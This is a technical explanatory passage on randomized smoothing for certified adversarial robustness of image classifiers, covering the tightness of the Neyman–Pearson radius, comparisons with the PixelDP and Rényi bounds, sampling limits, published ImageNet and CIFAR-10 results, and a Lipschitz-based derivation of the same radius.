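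For p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, using both probabilities triples the radius, from 0.25σ to 0.77σ. When p_A is below ½, only the two-probability formula can certify anything. But within the radius based on p_A alone, "panda" is guaranteed a majority of the vote, not just more votes than any other class.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, expect the difference to matter most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over more classes. Cohen and colleagues used p_A alone because they had observed that the votes outside the top class typically went to one runner-up, which makes 1 − p_A close to p_B.

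Using one probability also keeps the statistics simple. Their procedure guesses the top class from 100 noisy copies, then computes a lower bound on its probability from 100,000 new ones and abstains if this bound is below ½. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) likewise proves its main results with one probability and puts the tighter version in an appendix.

Estimating p_B as well requires more noisy copies, but seemingly far fewer than *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) states, which is more than C times as many for C classes. One set of copies provides the counts for all the classes at once. Delattre and colleagues keep the same copies and divide the permitted error probability by the number of classes, so that the bounds for all classes hold together. According to Voráček, the width of a confidence interval is roughly proportional to √(log(1/error)/n) for n copies. With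 1,000 classes, the permitted error for each falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. This doubles the logarithm, so about twice as many copies give intervals of the same width.

Delattre and colleagues warn against dividing the error by two instead of by the number of classes, a mistake they attribute to earlier work, including Voráček's. Their warning is right when the same counts both select the top class and bound its probability, because the class with the highest count may lead by chance. Dividing by two is enough if a separate sample selects the top class, as in Cohen and colleagues' procedure. This is because the highest count among the other classes is never below the true runner-up's count, so it gives an upper bound at least as high as the runner-up's own count would.

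*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) bounds p_A and p_B separately only if a first sample identifies a runner-up with statistical significance. Otherwise, it sets p_B = 1 − p_A. Even a first sample of 1,000 copies, up from 100, identified a runner-up in only about 30% of cases.

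## Why the radius cannot be enlarged, and why it is exact for linear classifiers

With two classes, the half-space classifier shows that no proof from p_A alone can certify a radius above σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues proved the corresponding result for any number of classes, which they call Theorem 2:

if p_A + p_B ≤ 1, then for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ > R there is a base classifier that is consistent with p_A and p_B at x, but whose smoothed classifier does not return the top class at x + δ.

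Someone who knows only p_A and p_B cannot rule out that the network in use is this classifier, and so cannot certify δ. A better analysis of the same votes could improve the PixelDP and Rényi bounds, but Theorem 2 shows that it could not enlarge this radius.

### A classifier that changes its answer beyond R

The proof constructs the classifier explicitly. Fix a perturbation δ longer than R, and let s again be the position along δ, measured from x. The classifier f* returns

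- "panda" where s ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A),
- "gibbon" where s ≥ −σΦ⁻¹(p_B),
- other classes in between.

The "panda" and "gibbon" regions are the half-spaces A and B from the proof of the certificate, so their shares of the vote at x are exactly p_A and p_B. By that proof, the two shares are equal when ‖δ‖ = R. For any longer δ, "gibbon" gets more votes than "panda".

Take p_A = 0.6, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 1 again, which gives R = 0.77. Let three further classes divide the middle into slabs that each hold 10% of the votes at x. A perturbation of length 0.9 then has this effect:

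| Class | Region along δ | Share at x | Share at x + δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Panda" | below 0.25 | 60% | 26% |
| Three other classes together | 0.25 to 1.28 | 30% | 39% |
| "Gibbon" | above 1.28 | 10% | 35% |

None of the three middle classes gets more than 17% at x + δ, so g returns "gibbon".

Excluding strange functions from the search for the worst classifier does not enlarge R, because f* is not strange. A classifier that gives each class a score linear in s and picks the highest score divides the space into consecutive slabs, as f* does. A single-layer neural network can compute such scores, so knowing that f is a neural network does not enlarge R unless one also knows something that rules out this particular network. For other kinds of classifier, a restriction can help. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019)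 uses the structure of decision trees to obtain stronger guarantees for them against changes to a limited number of input features.

### Filling the middle

The two half-spaces must not overlap, because f* can return only one class at each point. They are disjoint when Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B), which is equivalent to p_A + p_B ≤ 1. The true probabilities always satisfy this condition, but a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B may sum to more than 1. In that case, 1 minus the lower bound on p_A is a tighter upper bound on p_B.

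The construction also needs enough classes to fill the middle, which Cohen and colleagues do not check. The middle holds a share 1 − p_A − p_B of the votes at x, and no class there may exceed p_B. With C classes in all, C − 2 are available, so we need (C − 2)p_B ≥ 1 − p_A − p_B, or

p_A + (C − 1)p_B ≥ 1.

The true probabilities also satisfy this condition, since the C − 1 classes below the top one share 1 − p_A and none has more than p_B. Estimated bounds can violate it. For example, with three classes, we may know only that p_A is at least 0.6 and p_B is at most 0.1. If both bounds hold with equality, the middle region contains the remaining 30% of the probability, but the one class left to fill it can take at most 10%.

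Theorem 2 as stated is false in this case. The two lower classes have at most 20% between them, so the top class must have at least 80%, and the radius is 1.06σ instead of 0.77σ. Raising the bound on p_A to 1 − (C − 1)p_B before using the formula fixes this. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) includes the missing condition in its version of the theorem. Implementations that set p_B = 1 − p_A avoid the problem, because the middle is then empty.

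Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study systems that reject some of the noisy copies, for example those on which the network is unsure, and take the vote among the rest. They prove that R is still the largest radius that can be certified from the two leading shares. Their proof uses two opposite half-lines with a rejected interval between them.

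Their result holds only if the shares are fractions of all the noisy copies. In one of their examples, σ is 1, x = −0.1, and the filter keeps only points below −1, which are labelled 0, and points above 1, which are labelled 1. These regions contain 18.4% and 13.6% of the noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.1, exactly the distance to the point where the vote changes. The top class has 57.6% of the retained copies, and putting that share into the formula gives a false radius of 0.19.

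### Why the other probabilities do not help

The certificate uses only the two largest class probabilities, and using the rest would not enlarge R. Suppose we know all the probabilities p_A, p_B, p₃, …, p_C. The last C − 2 add up to 1 − p_A − p_B, which is the share of the middle, so we can cut the middle into slabs with shares p₃ to p_C. The resulting classifier has all these probabilities at x, and "gibbon" still overtakes "panda" at R.

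The other probabilities do matter for a weaker guarantee. Jia and colleagues certify that a class stays among the k most probable, which suits applications such as web search that return several answers. "Panda" leaves the top two only if two classes overtake it, and these cannot both occupy the half-space that gains the most votes. They have to share it. The radius is the largest of k candidates, one for each t from 1 to k, and each candidate solves

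Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_t) + R/σ) / t,

where p_A is now the probability of the class to be certified. To find q_t, take the k most probable rivals and add up the t smallest of their probabilities. When k = 1, this reduces to the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

Suppose σ = 1, "panda" has 40% of the votes and "gibbon" 20%. If a third class, "lemur", also has 20%, "panda" is certain to stay first up to a distance of 0.29 and to stay in the top two up to 0.36. If instead every other class has at most 5%, the radius for first place is still 0.29, but the radius for the top two rises to 0.70.

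### The certified set is exactly a ball

The certificate covers every perturbation shorter than R, and Theorem 2 shows that a counterexample exists for every longer one. The perturbations that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone therefore form exactly an L2 ball, apart from its surface, where a tie is possible. An ellipsoid that extends beyond the ball in one direction cannot be certified, and neither can the ball with a single outside point added.

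No single classifier is vulnerable on all sides of this ball. For the two-class version of f*, a perturbation changes the answer only if it moves the input by at least R in the direction of δ. Moving it in the opposite direction gives "panda" more votes, and moving it perpendicular to δ leaves the vote frequencies unchanged. But every direction has its own worst classifier, and we cannot tell from the vote frequencies at x which of them, if any, is in use. A perturbation is safe for all of them only if it moves the input by less than R in every direction, which means its length is below R.

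### Linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier computes w·x + b for a fixed list of weights w and a fixed number b, and returns one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Its boundary is flat, and the distance from x to the boundary is

D = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Smoothing does not change this classifier. With noise z, the result is w·x + b + w·z, which is normally distributed around w·x + b with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The probability of a positive result is therefore

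Φ((w·x + b) / (σ‖w‖)),

which is above ½ exactly when w·x + b is positive. So g returns the same class as f at every point off the boundary, whatever the noise level.

The certificate also returns the true distance. By the same calculation, the top class has probability p_A = Φ(D/σ), whichever side of the boundary x is on. The radius for two classes is then

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D.

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), then w·x + b = 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 and ‖w‖ = 5, so the distance from x to the boundary is D = 8/5 = 1.6. The nearest boundary point is (2.04, −0.28). With σ = 1, the top class has p_A = Φ(1.6) = 0.945, and R = 1 × 1.6 = 1.6. With σ = 0.5, p_A = Φ(3.2) = 0.9993, and R = 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6. R stays the same because halving σ doubles the number of standard deviations between x and the boundary.

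This agreement requires exact probabilities. With 100,000 noisy copies and a permitted error of one in a thousand, a typical sample certifies a radius of about 1.58 at σ = 1 and 1.55 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, where p_A is within a ten-billionth of 1, even a unanimous vote certifies only 0.95.

A linear classifier is a useful test of the formula, which recovers the distance D to the boundary from the vote alone, without using w or b. Such a classifier doesn't need smoothing, since smoothing leaves it unchanged and D is easy to compute directly.

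### Two meanings of "tight"

"Tight" can mean two different things here. Theorem 2 proves that, for every base classifier, nobody can derive a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. The calculation above proves that, for two-class linear classifiers, the certified radius equals the true radius, which is the distance to the nearest point where the top class no longer wins.

In a footnote, Cohen and colleagues distinguish Theorem 2 from the result for linear classifiers. Theorem 2 is about finding a classifier whose answer changes under a given perturbation, while the linear result is about finding a perturbation just beyond R that changes a given classifier's answer. Lee and colleagues use separate terms, calling a certificate "exact" if it gives the true radius and "tight" if it is the best possible over all classifiers with the observed probability.

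*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) compares the lowest vote share that the actual classifier can reach under perturbations up to a given length with the lowest share that any classifier with the same probabilities at x can reach. The paper calls the first value the perfect certificate and the difference the underestimation. For a two-class linear classifier under Gaussian noise, the underestimation is zero.

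### An interval instead of a half-space

A one-dimensional example is enough to make the certificate inexact. Let f return class A on the interval from −2 to 2 and class B everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 1, class A has probability

p_A = P(−2 ≤ Z ≤ 2) = 0.9545,

and the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.9545) = 1.69. If the input moves to t, the share of class A becomes Φ(2 − t) − Φ(−2 − t), which reaches ½ at t = 2.00. The certificate therefore misses about 0.31 of the true radius. The table compares the actual share of class A with the share that the worst classifier would give it.

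| Distance moved | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.69 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of class A, interval | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Share of class A, half-space | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Both classifiers give class B 4.55% of the votes at x = 0. For the half-space classifier, all of these votes lie on the side the input moves towards. For the interval classifier, only half of them do, and the other half lie on the opposite side, where votes become rarer as the noise shifts with the input.

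Changing the noise level also gives different results for the two shapes. The linear classifier had R = 1.6 at both noise levels, whereas for the interval the certified radius depends on σ:

| Noise level σ | p_A | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.954 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.95 | 1.87 |

With little noise, almost no votes come from the far side, so the nearer boundary acts like the edge of a half-space. With more noise, the second boundary matters more, and at σ = 2 the certified radius is about half the true radius.

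The gap can also be infinite. Cohen and colleagues exchange the two classes, so that f returns class B on a short interval around 0 and class A elsewhere. With σ = 1 and an interval from −0.613 to 0.613, class A has 54% of the votes at x = 0, which certifies a radius of 0.1. But class B's share is largest at x = 0, where the noise is centred on the interval, so class A wins at every input and the true radius is infinite. Widening the interval until class A's share at 0 is just above one half makes the certified radius arbitrarily small.

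With two classes and p_A below 1, the certificate is exact only for linear classifiers. Suppose the certified and true radii agree at some x. Then some perturbation of length R leaves "panda" with exactly half the votes, the lowest share the Neyman–Pearson lemma allows. The proof of the lemma replaced the shifted density by t times the original one, inside and outside the half-space S. Each replacement lowers the bound unless f returns "panda" almost everywhere inside S and almost nowhere outside it. So f must be the half-space classifier, except on a set of zero volume. For every other two-class classifier, including any neural network with a curved boundary, the true radius is larger than R at every input.

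### What more information would buy

The limit in Theorem 2 depends on what we know about f, and the interval example shows how the limit changes with more knowledge. Suppose the points to the left of −2 and to the right of 2 now belong to two different classes, each with 2.3% of the votes. This is a three-class linear classifier, so the exactness result does not extend beyond two classes. At x = 0 with σ = 1, the best possible radius is:

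| What we know about f | Best certified radius |
|---|---|
| p_A | 1.69 |
| p_A and p_B | 1.85 |
| The probabilities of all the classes | 1.85 |
| p_A and its gradient at x | 2.00 |
| f itself | 2.00 |

The gradient of p_A measures how fast p_A changes as the input starts to move. For a half-space classifier with p_A = 0.954, p_A falls at a rate of 0.096 per unit of distance. For the interval, the rate is zero because the votes lost at one end equal the votes gained at the other. A zero gradient therefore rules out the half-space. Under a generalised form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst classifier with this p_A and a zero gradient returns class A exactly on the interval from −2 to 2, so the certificate becomes exact for the interval classifier. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) develops certificates from p_A and its gradient. For an image, however, the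 gradient has one component per colour value, and Ettedgui and colleagues describe such derivatives as extremely demanding to compute.

Ettedgui and colleagues propose running f under several noise distributions and using the extra vote frequencies only for the certificate, while g still predicts with the original noise. In the interval example, a second run at σ = 2 would give class A 68% of the votes, whereas a half-space classifier with its boundary at 1.69 would give it 80%. This difference rules out the half-space and allows a radius above 1.69. They prove that with enough noise distributions the method gets arbitrarily close to the perfect certificate, but the number their proof requires grows exponentially with the input dimension.

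## The three bounds compared, in numbers and on images

PixelDP, the Rényi bound and the Neyman–Pearson bound all compute a radius from the same two vote shares, so we can compare them on the same inputs. The table uses σ = 1 and p_B = 1 − p_A. Multiplying an entry by σ gives the radius at any other noise level.

| Formula | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
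| PixelDP | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Rényi | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.91 | 2.58 | infinite |
| Neyman–Pearson | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 | infinite |

With two classes, the PixelDP radius is always less than a third of the Neyman–Pearson radius. The ratio peaks at a p_A of a little over 0.9, then falls because the PixelDP radius is capped at 0.57σ. At p_A = 0.999 the ratio is 18%.

The Rényi radius is a much steadier fraction of the Neyman–Pearson radius, 80% at p_A = 0.6 and 83% at 0.999. The fraction approaches 1 slowly as the vote becomes unanimous, and is still only 86% when one noisy copy in a million is classified as the other class. Most of the improvement over PixelDP therefore came with the Rényi bound in September 2018, and the Neyman–Pearson bound then enlarged the radius by another 20% to 25%.

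Li and colleagues add in the NeurIPS version of their paper that their radius is more than twice PixelDP's when the two largest probabilities are far apart, and they call this the most common case in practice. The ratio in the table is already 2.6 at p_A = 0.9.

### The vote each formula requires

To see how the choice of formula affects certified accuracy, we can fix a radius and find the smallest p_A at which each formula certifies it, again with two classes.

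| Formula | 0.25σ | 0.5σ | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 81.2% | 95.6% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Rényi | 62.3% | 73.4% | 89.3% | 99.25% | 99.98% |
| Neyman–Pearson | 59.9% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.87% |

To certify a radius of 0.5σ, PixelDP allows only 4.4% of the votes to go against the top class, while the Neyman–Pearson bound allows 30.9%. At 3σ, the Rényi bound allows about 2 dissenting votes in 10,000, and the Neyman–Pearson bound allows 13 or 14. That is about seven times as many, even though the radii the two bounds give for the same vote split differ by less than a fifth.

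### Estimating the vote from samples

Cohen and colleagues compute the radius from a lower confidence bound on p_A. They guess the top class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then count how often f returns that class on 100,000 new copies. From this count they compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the smallest p_A at which a count at least this high would have a probability of 0.001. If the bound is below ½, as it usually is when the first 100 copies suggest the wrong class, the procedure abstains. It has at most a 0.001 chance of returning a radius within which g's answer can change.

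For most votes this costs little. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies go to "panda", the lower bound is 0.897 and the radius falls from 1.28σ to about 1.26σ. The cost is much greater for votes that are close to unanimous. Suppose all n copies agree. A class with probability p_A wins all n of them with probability p_A^n, so the lower bound is the p_A for which

p_A^n = 0.001, or p_A = 0.001^(1/n).

With n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.99993) = 3.81σ. No image can get a larger one, even if f returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of copies:

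| Noisy copies | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible radius ÷ σ | 1.50 | 2.46 | 3.20 | 3.81 | 4.35 |

Cohen and colleagues give a round figure of 100,000 copies for a radius of 4σ. The number required is about 218,000, and a radius of 5σ takes 24 million. They needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies, so at that speed a radius of 5σ would take more than seven hours per image.

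At σ = 0.25, if all noisy copies of an image get the same label, the largest L2 radius the Neyman–Pearson formula can certify is 0.95. The limit is 0.81 for the Rényi formula and 0.14 for PixelDP. More copies would raise the first two limits but not PixelDP's, which comes from the formula itself.

Reducing the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.74σ, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly depends on this setting. Predicting a class without certifying a radius took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies at σ = 0.25. This procedure gave the right class for 65% of images and abstained on 12%, but g was wrong on most of the images where it abstained.

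### The 2019 results on ImageNet

The ImageNet base classifiers were ResNet-50 networks, a standard 50-layer design. Cohen and colleagues trained one for each noise level, which took about three days on four graphics cards. They certified every hundredth image of the validation set, 500 in all. This takes about 15 hours for each network, and certifying the full set of 50,000 would take about two months on one card.

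For each radius, the table gives the highest certified accuracy they reached, the noise level they used to reach it, and the ordinary accuracy of the same smoothed classifier.

| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The paper's summary table lists σ = 0.50 and an ordinary accuracy of 57% for radius 2.0. This must be an error, since the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.50 is 1.91. The appendix gives a certified accuracy at radius 2.0 of 0% for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00.

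Two kinds of sampling error affect these figures. First, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, so Cohen and colleagues call the accuracies approximate. They also derive a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence, which reduces 49% only to 48%. The second error is larger and comes from using only 500 images. An accuracy near 50% on that sample has a margin of error of about 4 points as an estimate for the whole validation set.

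We can also infer from these results how decisive the votes were. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 is 2σ, which requires a p_A of at least 97.7%. The classifier reached this on 49% of all images, or nearly three quarters of the 67% it classified correctly. For these images, the Neyman–Pearson radius is at least 3.7 times PixelDP's. Real networks therefore often produce votes at the right-hand end of the first table, where PixelDP does worst.

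### The 2019 results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues used a residual network with 110 layers and certified all 10,000 test images, at 15 seconds each.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
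| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

Certified accuracy is zero beyond the largest radius that sampling can certify, which is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25. As on ImageNet, the best noise level rises with the radius.

ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, yet its certified accuracies are higher at the same radii, 49% against 43% at 0.5 and 37% against 22% at 1.0. Larger images can be classified under more noise, but the same radius is also a weaker guarantee for them. A perturbation of length 1.0, spread evenly, changes every colour value by 4.6 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and by only 0.66 on ImageNet.

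### One set of networks, three formulas

Cohen and colleagues also certified one ImageNet classifier, with σ = 0.25, under all three formulas. The network and its votes were the same each time, so any difference comes from the formula. The Neyman–Pearson curve is the highest in their plot.

We can calculate the size of the difference from the published accuracies. When p_B = 1 − p_A, all three radii depend only on p_A, so each PixelDP or Rényi radius corresponds to exactly one Neyman–Pearson radius. For example, when p_A is 95.6%, PixelDP gives a radius of 0.5σ and the Neyman–Pearson formula gives 1.70σ. PixelDP's certified accuracy at 0.5σ is therefore the Neyman–Pearson accuracy at 1.70σ. At σ = 1.00, the published Neyman–Pearson accuracies are 26% at radius 1.5 and 19% at radius 2.0, so interpolation gives PixelDP an accuracy of about 23% at radius 0.5.

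The next table does this for the three ImageNet networks and gives the best result at each radius. The PixelDP and Rényi figures are estimates interpolated between the published radii.

| Formula | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Rényi | 44% to 49% | 34% | 16% |
| Neyman–Pearson | 49% | 37% | 19% |

At radius 0.5, replacing the PixelDP formula with the Neyman–Pearson formula more than doubles certified accuracy. PixelDP can reach this radius only with the noisiest of the three networks, whose ordinary accuracy is 44%, while the Neyman–Pearson formula can reach it with the least noisy one. A larger radius per unit of noise therefore certifies more images at a given σ and also allows a smaller σ. At radii 1.0 and 2.0, PixelDP certifies nothing with any of these networks.

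Replacing the Rényi formula with the Neyman–Pearson formula raises certified accuracy by only about 3 points at radii 1.0 and 2.0. The gain is small because many images have nearly unanimous votes, and the Rényi formula still certifies most of them at those radii even though it gives a radius a fifth smaller.

### What the networks and their training contributed

The advance over PixelDP on ImageNet came from a tighter bound rather than better networks. With noise of about σ = 0.25, Lecuyer and colleagues had reached 68.3% ordinary accuracy, and Cohen and colleagues reached 67%. Both groups trained on noisy images. The PixelDP formula could not certify a radius above 0.14 for either classifier.

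The network mattered more in the comparison with other kinds of certified defence. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a method from Wong and Kolter's group that uses optimisation duality and gives certificates with no chance of error. With the 110-layer network, smoothing had clearly higher certified accuracy at every radius. With the same small network that the rival method used, smoothing was still ahead at all but the smallest radii, so only part of its lead came from being free to use a large network. Cohen and colleagues attribute the rest to the rival training method, which restricts a network so heavily that many of its weights become zero.

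They also compared a smoothed 20-layer network with two other certified defences, one on CIFAR-10 and one on SVHN, and the smoothed network again had higher certified accuracy. It was also larger than either of the other networks, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of smoothing from that of size.

Training affects the certificate through p_A. Cohen and colleagues fixed the prediction noise at σ = 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was highest when the two matched, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

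Li and colleagues, who used the smaller Rényi radius, improved their results significantly with stability training, which penalizes outputs that change under noise. With this training, a network with seven convolutional layers reached a certified accuracy of 65.6% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14, compared with 53.0% for the best single network from Wong and Kolter's group. In their reply to the tighter bound, Li and colleagues point out that Cohen and colleagues trained only on noisy images, without stability training. Stability training can be combined with the tighter bound because the Neyman–Pearson formula applies to any base classifier.

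### Larger base classifiers since 2019

The accuracies above are out of date, but the formula is still in use. Researchers have since mostly tried to raise p_A with stronger networks. One approach, denoised smoothing, puts a network that removes noise in front of an ordinary image classifier. The theorem still applies because the two networks together form the base classifier f.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, both from 2025, build on this approach. For ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. It draws 10,000 noisy copies per image, which would limit the radius to 3.2σ under the 2019 formula. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* uses a classifier of the same family that reaches 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images without smoothing. On MNIST, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised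 Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0% by training the classifier to be robust to the denoiser's errors.

Fine-tuning is an alternative to a separate denoiser. In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) adapted a large pre-trained vision transformer to noisy images by training only a few added parameters. They claim in the abstract certified accuracies of over 98% on CIFAR-10 and over 61% on ImageNet but give no radius for either, so neither figure can be ranked against the 2019 results, where a single ImageNet classifier scored 67% at radius 0 and 49% at radius 0.5.

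## The Lipschitz reading of the same radius, mid-2019

The Neyman–Pearson proof compares noise centred at x with noise centred at x + δ. The same radius also follows from a limit on how fast an average over Gaussian noise can change as its centre moves. Because the probability of "panda" has a limit on how fast it can fall, an attacker has to move the input some minimum distance to bring it down to one half. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used this argument in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* to give a shorter proof of Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) independently proved the same limit in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, for a problem other than classification.

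A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which it can change, which for a differentiable function is its steepest slope. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier has no Lipschitz constant because its output jumps from one class to another. The scores used to choose the class can have one. If we know how fast these scores can change, we can compute a certified radius from the top class's lead over the runner-up.

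### A limit on the slope

Let h be any function of the input with values between 0 and 1. For votes, h is 1 where f returns "panda" and 0 elsewhere, but h can also be the score that a network gives "panda". Its average under the noise is

p(x) = E[h(x + z)],

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The p_A of the certificate is the value of p at the input we want to certify.

Even if h jumps, p does not. We can write the average as an integral over the noisy points u = x + z:

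p(x) = ∫ h(u) μ(u − x) du,

where μ is the density of the noise. Now x appears only in μ, which is smooth and proportional to exp(−‖u − x‖²/(2σ²)). Differentiating with respect to x multiplies this density by (u − x)/σ², and u − x is just z. The gradient is therefore

∇p(x) = (1/σ²) E[z h(x + z)].

This is a form of Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian averages. (The appendix of Salman and colleagues has the sign reversed at this step, which does no harm because they take absolute values next.)

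To get the slope in one direction, take a vector v of length 1 and let s = z·v be the position of the noise along v. Then s is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the slope is

(1/σ²) E[s h(x + z)].

Points with positive s raise this average and points with negative s lower it. Since h must lie between 0 and 1, the average is largest when h is 1 wherever s is positive and 0 elsewhere. The positive half of s contributes σ/√(2π), so

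slope of p ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ.

The bound is exact for a half-space whose boundary passes through x.

For σ = 1, Salman and colleagues state the limit as √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, twice what probabilities require. Their proof uses only |h| ≤ 1, so it counts both halves of s as if h could be −1 on the negative side. Their statement is still true, and √(2/π) is the exact constant for functions with values between −1 and 1. *GREAT Score* (2023) takes the same constant from lecture notes by Jerry Li, one of Salman's co-authors, and applies it to functions with values between 0 and 1.

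### The radius from the slope alone

With two classes, "panda" loses only if p falls from p_A to ½. At a slope of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), this takes a distance of at least

√(2π) σ (p_A − ½).

The table compares this radius with the one from the larger constant and with the Neyman–Pearson radius, all as multiples of σ.

| Bound | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
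| Slope at most √(2/π)/σ | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Slope at most 1/(σ√(2π)) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Neyman–Pearson | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 | infinite |

Although the derivation takes only a few lines of calculus, the sharp slope bound gives a larger radius than the Rényi bound for p_A up to about 0.88. Even the larger constant gives a larger radius than PixelDP at every value in the table. But the radius cannot exceed about 1.25σ, because p can fall by at most ½ before the vote is tied.

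Salman and colleagues remark that the slope bound and the full theorem give the same guarantee when the gap between p_A and p_B is small. This is true if the slope bound uses the sharp constant and both probabilities are close to ½. With the constant they print, the slope bound gives half the theorem's radius.

The cap at 1.25σ comes from assuming that p can fall at its steepest rate all the way from 1 to ½. The half-space that reaches this rate has its boundary through x, so p is exactly ½ there. When p is 99.9%, it cannot fall nearly as fast, because the boundary of the class's region has to lie far from x, where there are few noisy copies. We therefore need the steepest slope for each value of p.

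### The sharper limit

The expectation E[s h(x + z)] weights each point's s by h. If the average of h is fixed at p, the expectation is therefore largest when h is 1 at the points with the largest s, which make up a share p of the noise, and 0 elsewhere. These points form the half-space s ≥ c, with c = −σΦ⁻¹(p).

To check that nothing does better, let h* be 1 on this half-space and 0 elsewhere, and let h be any other function with the same average. Where s ≥ c, h* is 1 and h cannot be larger. Where s < c, h* is 0 and h cannot be smaller. So the product (s − c)(h* − h) is never negative, and neither is its average:

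E[s h*] − E[s h] ≥ c (E[h*] − E[h]) = 0.

The best value is the part of the average of s that comes from s ≥ c. Writing φ for the standard normal density, φ(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π), this part equals σφ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Dividing by σ² gives

slope of p ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.

The gradient bound falls from the earlier 0.40/σ at p = ½ to 0.18/σ at p = 0.9 and 0.0034/σ at p = 0.999.

Now measure the vote by Φ⁻¹(p) instead of p. By the chain rule, this multiplies the slope by the derivative of Φ⁻¹, which is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), and the two factors cancel:

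slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) ≤ 1/σ.

The limit is now the same for every p, so integrating it along the straight line from x to x + δ is easy. The line has length ‖δ‖, and Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most ‖δ‖/σ along it. (If p is exactly 0 or 1 at some point, Φ⁻¹(p) is infinite, but then h is constant almost everywhere and p never changes.)

Apply this to the top class, which may fall by ‖δ‖/σ, and to the runner-up, which may rise by the same amount. At x + δ, the difference between their Φ⁻¹ values is at least

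Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) − 2‖δ‖/σ,

which is positive exactly when ‖δ‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) = R.

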